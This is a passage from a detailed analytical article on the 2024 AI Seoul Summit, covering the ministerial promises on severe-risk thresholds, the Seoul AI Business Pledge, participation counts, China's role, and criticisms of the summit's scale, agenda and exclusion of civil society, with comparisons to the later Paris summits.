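The news site Transformer blamed the French hosts, arguing in *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* that Paris was supposed to build on the Seoul promises but "ignored them entirely". That may explain why nobody held governments to account at the summit, but the proposals were due before it began, and the OECD's experts were still debating the basics three months earlier. The promise also seems to have had few advocates. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, left the governments' thresholds off its list of the three initiatives on which Paris most needed progress reports. The three, given in *What Success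 Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, were the companies' frameworks, the scientific report and the network of institutes.

The difficulty of measurement is a better excuse, but only a partial one. Raman and colleagues argued for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, and ministers had asked only for proposals to consider, so the governments could have put forward rough, provisional thresholds. The OECD survey and the Paris session carried out part of paragraph W3, the plan to consult companies, academics and civil society, but the governments did not turn the results into a common position.

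The scientific report, which ministers also discussed that day, did appear on time. Yoshua Bengio's team had published the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI the week before, with an advisory panel from 30 countries, the UN and the EU and a secretariat in the UK's AI Safety Institute. Bhatti told the Commons it had taken six months, whereas the UN's climate panel publishes its reports every five to seven years. The team found that AI could improve well-being and speed up science but could also help people run disinformation campaigns and scams. It also found that future advances might disrupt jobs and widen inequality. According to the UK government, all existing methods of assessing a model's risk had limitations, and experts disagreed about current capabilities and the pace of progress. Ministers resolved to support further reports. The full version was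 published in January 2025 as the International AI Safety Report, in time for the French summit. Transformer complained that the summit's organisers had relegated it to a side event. A second full edition followed in February 2026.

### The AI Global Forum

South Korea's foreign ministry held the AI Global Forum at KIST on the same day. According to the plan The Asia Business Daily published beforehand, ministers and other senior figures would meet at a roundtable in the morning, and the afternoon's expert sessions would be streamed live on YouTube.

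Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul opened the forum, presenting it as a place where governments, companies and others could discuss AI together (Cho, 2024, *Opening Remarks AI Global Forum*). Cho worried most that if every country and international body wrote its own rules, companies would struggle to comply and people would be unsure of their rights. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo spoke next about safety as a commercial matter, calling it a "crucial factor determining sustainability in the global market" (The Korea Times, *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum*).

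The keynote speakers were Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and Marc Raibert, the founder of the robotics company Boston Dynamics. Raibert said that about 100 companies would be making humanoid robots by the end of the year but that none of the robots seemed able to do useful work yet. Ng challenged the approach to regulation that ministers were about to adopt in the same institute. He argued that governments should regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Scholar Professor Andrew Ng*. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into good products or bad ones, and said an engineer who tried to make the motor safe for every use would end up with a very small motor. Ng also warned that some companies were lobbying against open-source AI to protect their investments.

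Ng's argument is persuasive when the harm would come through a recognisable product. A regulator can set rules for a medical device largely regardless of which model it uses. The argument is weaker for the severe risks in the Ministerial Statement, because someone seeking help with a biological weapon could ask a general-purpose model directly, and there would be no maker of a weapons application to regulate. Ministers also partly agreed with Ng, since they included a model's uses and the context of its deployment among their criteria for judging risk.

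The first expert session was about digital rights and inclusion. Kang Do-hyun, a vice minister of science, presented Yoon's Digital Bill of Rights and 20 policy tasks for implementing it, which the government had announced the day before. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Global AI Experts Unite*, a Polish official called for watermarks on AI-generated content and better protection of teenagers online, while speakers from Naver and Amazon's cloud business described their companies' work on privacy and child safety. These are mostly problems of AI already in use, unlike the self-replicating models in the Ministerial Statement. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*, in Ng's newsletter, describes the discussions as focusing "at least as much on promoting innovation" as on reducing "hypothetical risks".

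### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

Lee announced the Seoul AI Business Pledge at the forum's opening, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development*. Fourteen companies signed it, six of them Korean: Samsung Electronics, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, KT, Naver and Kakao. The others were Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM, Anthropic, Adobe, Cohere and Salesforce. Cisco joined on 13 August 2024, as "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) records.

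The pledge follows the hosts' three priorities. On safety, the companies committed to managing risks internally, monitoring safety incidents and working on ways to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarking. On innovation, they promised to keep investing in advanced models, work with smaller firms and train specialists, for example through internships. On inclusivity, they said they would support AI development in poorer countries and launch services for socially vulnerable people.

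The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the day before are much narrower and more demanding.

| | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Seoul AI Business Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original signatories | 16 companies | 14 companies |
| Main subject | Severe risks from frontier models | Responsible development, innovation and wider access to AI |
| Severe-risk thresholds | Each company sets its own | None |
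| When to stop | If a company cannot keep a model's risks below its thresholds | No such promise |
| Published safety framework | Due before the French summit | Not required |

Eight companies signed both the pledge and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and Samsung. Adobe, Salesforce and the other four Korean companies signed only the pledge. Its signatories "recognize" the commitments and say they will work "in line with" them, but the pledge did not oblige them to set thresholds or publish a framework. LG AI Research, for instance, develops its own large language models but did not promise in Seoul to stop work on one that proved too dangerous.

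## Who took part, and the criticisms of scale and agenda

Published counts of the countries at the AI Seoul Summit range from 19 to 30. The UK government's list of participants has 20 governments, plus the European Commission, the OECD and the UN. In its official programme, the UK government promised a ministers' session with 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The Korean news agency Yonhap reported 19 countries, in a story the Philippine News Agency carried as *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024). But 27 countries and the EU signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

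The figure of 30 probably describes Yoshua Bengio's scientific report rather than the meeting. The programme refers to countries "participating in the International AI Safety Report", and the report's advisory panel had members from 30 countries. Yonhap's figure matches the 21 delegations that The Asia Business Daily counted at the ministers' session, if two of those delegations came from the EU and the UN. That leaves one of the 20 governments on the UK list unexplained. The Asia Business Daily's two reports on the session named all of them except Italy and Saudi Arabia. Italy had taken part in the leaders' session the day before and Saudi Arabia had not, so Italy was probably the one that joined only online.

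Eight countries signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) but are not on the list of participants: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. The ministers wrote in it that they were acting "based on the discussion" at their session, but these eight countries seem to have had nobody there. Their signatures are therefore evidence only that they supported the text. China was the only participant that did not sign.

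The number of countries signing hardly changed from Bletchley, where 28 had endorsed the Declaration. Brazil, China and Ireland did not sign this time, while Mexico and New Zealand signed for the first time. Attendance fell much further, compared with the list of confirmed Bletchley attendees in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023).

| On the official lists | Bletchley | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
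| Governments, including the hosts | 28 | 20 |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | 3 |
| Academic and civil-society bodies | 46 | 9 |
| Companies and industry bodies | 40 | 18 |

All 20 governments in Seoul had also been at Bletchley. Rwanda was the only African government on the list, after Kenya and Nigeria dropped off, and no Latin American government was included. This was awkward for a summit that had just made inclusivity one of its three priorities. Academic and civil-society bodies had slightly outnumbered companies at Bletchley, but in Seoul companies outnumbered them two to one.

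### China's place at the summit

South Korea and the UK invited China to the ministers' session but not to the leaders' session. Nam reported that the Korean presidential office confirmed this on the eve of the summit and said Beijing would send a "ranking official" to the ministers' session. According to CSIS, the hosts were following the invitation list from Bletchley, where China's position had been ambiguous. On the second day at Bletchley, Britain left China off its list of "like-minded" participants, but Beijing later said that its vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, had attended that day's ministerial meeting (The Japan Times, 2023).

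The UK government said that Chinese officials, academics, companies and civil-society representatives attended the Seoul summit in person and that China joined the discussions on AI safety. But China was "not part of the agreements", according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* mistakenly says that Chinese representatives signed the ministerial statement. China is not among the 27 countries named in the text.

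The UK government gave no reason for China's missing signature, and press accounts from the time report no explanation from Beijing. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) write in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, that China "refrained from signing" the Seoul Declaration but did not rule out taking part in future. That description fits the Ministerial Statement better, because the hosts had not invited China to the session that adopted the Declaration.

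One possible reason China did not sign the ministers' statement is that it built on a text the leaders had adopted the night before without China. By signing, Beijing would have endorsed the results of a meeting it had not been allowed to join. A general reluctance to sign such texts is less likely, because China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and later signed the final statement of the French summit in February 2025, along with around 60 other countries, according to RTHK (2025).

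The partial invitation had a practical drawback. At the ministers' session, Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety social enterprise, urged governments to agree on red lines, test models continually for early warnings and prepare responses for when a model crosses a threshold. Tse argued that the testing network had to cover "the key hubs of frontier AI development". In China, at least one government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded laboratories were already testing models for problems such as cybersecurity threats. But the leaders had agreed the day before to develop a network "among key partners", and China is not one of its ten members.

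### How the Reuters forecast held up

On 29 April, three weeks before the summit, Reuters predicted a thin turnout. Its report, which Daily Sabah carried, was detailed enough to compare with what happened.

| Reuters, 29 April 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Canada would not attend. | Canada took part on both days and signed. |
| The Netherlands would not attend. | It is not on the list of participants, but it signed the Ministerial Statement. |
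| Three senior EU commissioners, including Věra Jourová, would not attend. | Jourová joined the leaders' session online. |
| Brazil was undecided because of a clash with a G20 event. | Brazil is not on the list and did not sign. |
| Google DeepMind would not confirm its attendance. | Demis Hassabis joined the leaders, and a vice president, Tom Lue, joined the ministers. |

Contrary to the prediction, Canada took part, though its innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, apparently did not. On the same day, Hemmadi (2024), in *Champagne, Hinton to skip Korea AI summit; Bengio to participate*, reported that Champagne would miss the Seoul meeting because the Canadian House of Commons was sitting. Justin Trudeau joined the leaders by video link. The Asia Business Daily's *The Government Will Step Up to Ensure AI Safety and Sustainability* reported that Canada also had a delegation at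 the ministers' session, presumably led by someone more junior than Champagne.

A vice-president of the European Commission took part in the leaders' session, according to the Italian government's *President Meloni's video message to the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The countries signed the Ministerial Statement through their "Ministers" and the EU through a "representative". Switzerland had told Reuters that it would send an ambassador. Some delegations therefore probably did not send a minister to the "ministers' session".

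Even in the online session, fewer leaders took part live than the signatures suggest. Giorgia Meloni and Fumio Kishida sent video messages. The Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs recorded that Australia took part "only in the outcome document", although the Italian government listed Australia's leader among the participants. If the Japanese account is right, perhaps seven of the ten countries had a leader or vice-president on the call. Reuters was therefore right about the general decline but wrong about some of the names. The Netherlands stayed away but still signed, so absence did not mean opposition to what the summit agreed.

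### Whether the summit was too small

Fast Company Middle East's *The global AI safety movement is already dead*, published just before the summit opened, made the harshest criticism, arguing that a "drastically reduced guest list" showed that a united global movement for AI safety had died before it got started. Igor Szpotakowski, a researcher in AI law at Newcastle University, told the magazine that the British and South Korean governments apparently lacked the influence to attract other leaders. Szpotakowski also called the meeting low-key, with no major announcements from politicians or companies.

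Some of these criticisms proved wrong within the week. The magazine cited Canada as an absentee. It also contrasted Seoul with Bletchley, where Elon Musk had appeared alongside Rishi Sunak, but The Asia Business Daily lists Musk for the leaders' session. On the day the summit opened, 16 companies announced their safety commitments and 11 signatories backed a network of institutes.

CSIS acknowledged that attendance and press coverage had fallen, but considered this normal for a "mini summit". The organisers had always used that label, although Reuters reported that they had also "trailered an event comparable to Bletchley".

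A larger attendance might not have produced better results. The 11 signatories of the Statement of Intent had a working network within six months, while the 28 signatories of the Ministerial Statement do not appear to have produced their proposals on severe-risk thresholds by the French summit. The tasks differed in difficulty, so the comparison proves little about the effect of size, but it does count against the assumption that fewer participants meant a weaker outcome.

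### Whether the agenda was too broad

The other main criticism was that innovation and inclusivity had diluted the discussion of safety. CSIS thought this had "some merit", because its focus on safety had made Bletchley unusual among the many international meetings on AI. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*, Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, praised the summits as the only international forum where AI safety dominated the agenda. Innovation was already discussed in many other forums, so sharing this one risked more harm to the discussion of safety than to that of innovation.

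Yoon told the other leaders that South Korea would pursue the three goals "in a harmonious manner". He thought inclusivity would also make AI's progress sustainable by passing its benefits on to future generations. Yoon was arguing that the goals were compatible, which few critics denied. But the goals still had to compete for limited time and political attention at a summit whose formal sessions lasted less than five hours.

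Critics had complained that Bletchley concentrated on speculative risks, and some campaigners welcomed a wider agenda in Seoul because it brought in more known harms. Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for public influence over data and AI, told Computer Weekly that this was the summit's main achievement. Cantwell-Corn pointed to £8.5 million in British research grants for "systemic AI safety", announced during the summit. The UK government used the term to mean protecting society from problems such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. Cantwell-Corn hoped the research would also cover work, public services and market concentration.

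This was support for a broader idea of safety, and it does little to strengthen the case for adding innovation. A summit can discuss both biological weapons and job losses and still be about preventing harm, but promoting AI in manufacturing and finance is a different subject. Cantwell-Corn could therefore be right to welcome the attention to existing harms, and CSIS could also be right to worry about the loss of focus.

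The results suggest that the dilution was limited. AI safety was "front and centre" in Seoul, according to The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024). The Statement of Intent and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments dealt only with safety. The summit's easiest promises to check, on company frameworks, the network and severe-risk thresholds, were also about safety, while those on innovation and inclusivity were much vaguer.

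### Who was left out

The Bletchley summit had also drawn complaints about a lack of civil-society groups. Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's social effects, told Computer Weekly that the lack of trade unions and civil-society groups had "not necessarily been remedied this time around". The list included nine academic and civil-society bodies, one of them Davies's institute, but no trade union. Davies also found little civil-society involvement in the leadership of the new safety institutes.

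The critics' underlying concern was who would write the rules. Davies compared AI with medicines, which companies cannot sell until a regulator with legal powers has approved them. Under a voluntary system, AI companies could walk away from negotiations. Chris McClean of the technology consultancy Avanade disagreed, arguing that regulation had never kept pace with innovation and that governments should not lead the discussion. Even if McClean is right, companies need the public's trust, which is harder to win when the public's representatives are absent.

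The most detailed criticism came from South Korea. On 20 May, six Korean organisations, including the lawyers' association Minbyun, the digital-rights group Jinbonet and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, issued a joint statement in Korean and English (Minbyun, *인공지능의 위험성으로부터 시민의 안전과 인권을 보호하기 위한 견고한 국제규범을 마련할 것을*, 2024). They welcomed international discussion of AI's risks and hoped the summit would turn abstract principles into effective rules, but they objected to how the hosts were running it.

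Lee Jong-ho had promised to look for ways to share AI's benefits and narrow gaps in access. The groups replied that real inclusion meant respecting developing countries and marginalised people as "actors in the governance of AI", not only as beneficiaries or consumers. They wanted all countries to discuss the rules on equal terms, rather than in "an elite club of a few developed countries".

They also called the process opaque. They wrote that the summit's official website did not properly disclose how the meeting would work or which stakeholders would attend, and that the hosts had not even invited organisations critical of the South Korean government's AI policies. In the English version, the groups said this "inadvertently" undermined the value of inclusion. In the Korean version, they said without that qualifier that the exclusion damaged inclusion from the start.

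The groups' last complaint was that the science ministry contradicted itself on domestic law. The ministry wanted to prevent abuses such as deepfakes, but defended the lack of penalties in South Korea's AI bill by arguing that excessive regulation could hold back the industry. The groups called on the new National Assembly to pass a law with real force, and on governments to agree on international rules that would stop companies from evading national ones.

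The participant list supports their complaint about invitations. The only South Korean entries under academia and civil society are two universities, Seoul National University and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. "Elite club" fairly describes the leaders' session, which consisted of the G7, the EU and a few other rich countries. It fits the Ministerial Statement less well, because the signatories included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda, although three of those six are not on the participant list.

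The number of academic and civil-society bodies fell by four-fifths from Bletchley, while the number of companies fell by just over half. The hosts could reply that a short meeting has little room for dozens of organisations, but that does not explain why the first group shrank more. The hosts' own records support this criticism better than the other main ones.

### The later summits

The French summit of February 2025 is the best test of whether Seoul began a move away from safety. Discussions of risk there were "not so much deprioritised as excised", according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an analysis by RUSI, a British defence think tank. Organisations had to hold their sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Known harms received little more attention than speculative ones, so the summit had not simply shifted its focus from future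 dangers to present problems.

eTrade for all carried a more favourable analysis, which presented the change as progress towards the public good and immediate concerns. Its author still placed the break at Paris, describing a safety agenda that had "dominated Bletchley and Seoul". The UK, which had co-hosted Seoul, refused to sign the French summit's statement. It said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and failed to address national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. The United States also refused, and Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against over-regulation.

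The Seoul summit may have made the change easier. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada credited South Korea with broadening the discussions beyond safety and "setting the stage for the next summit". But France had its own reasons for the change. French officials told CSIS in 2024 that safety would be only one of five topics, and President Emmanuel Macron had been speaking of an AI "battle" over talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance. France went further than South Korea and the UK, which had added subjects to a safety summit, and built its summit around other subjects.

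India, which hosted the next summit in New Delhi, was closer to Seoul's third priority, inclusivity. At the French summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke of the need to avoid leaving the "global South" behind, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*. That suggests some continuity with Seoul, but remarks made before the New Delhi summit are weak evidence of how much attention safety received there.

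In November 2026 Macron brought safety back to the top of the agenda at a separate meeting in Paris. About 50 people took part, in person or online, including heads of government, researchers and the leaders of major AI companies, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). Nine governments and nine companies signed a text that the French presidency published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists loss of control among the risks and cites Seoul's Frontier AI Safety Commitments as part of the groundwork for cooperation. The developers also promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.

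The declaration weakens the case that Seoul began a steady retreat from safety. Two and a half years after the summit, the signatories returned to its narrowest and most safety-focused result. They also kept some of Seoul's balance, pairing protection from risk with innovation and wider access to AI.

But the revival had limited support. Of the ten countries behind the Seoul Declaration, only Canada, France, Japan and the UK signed. South Korea, the United States and China did not, and neither did Google, Meta, Amazon or xAI, all of which had made the Seoul commitments. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the new text lacked teeth.
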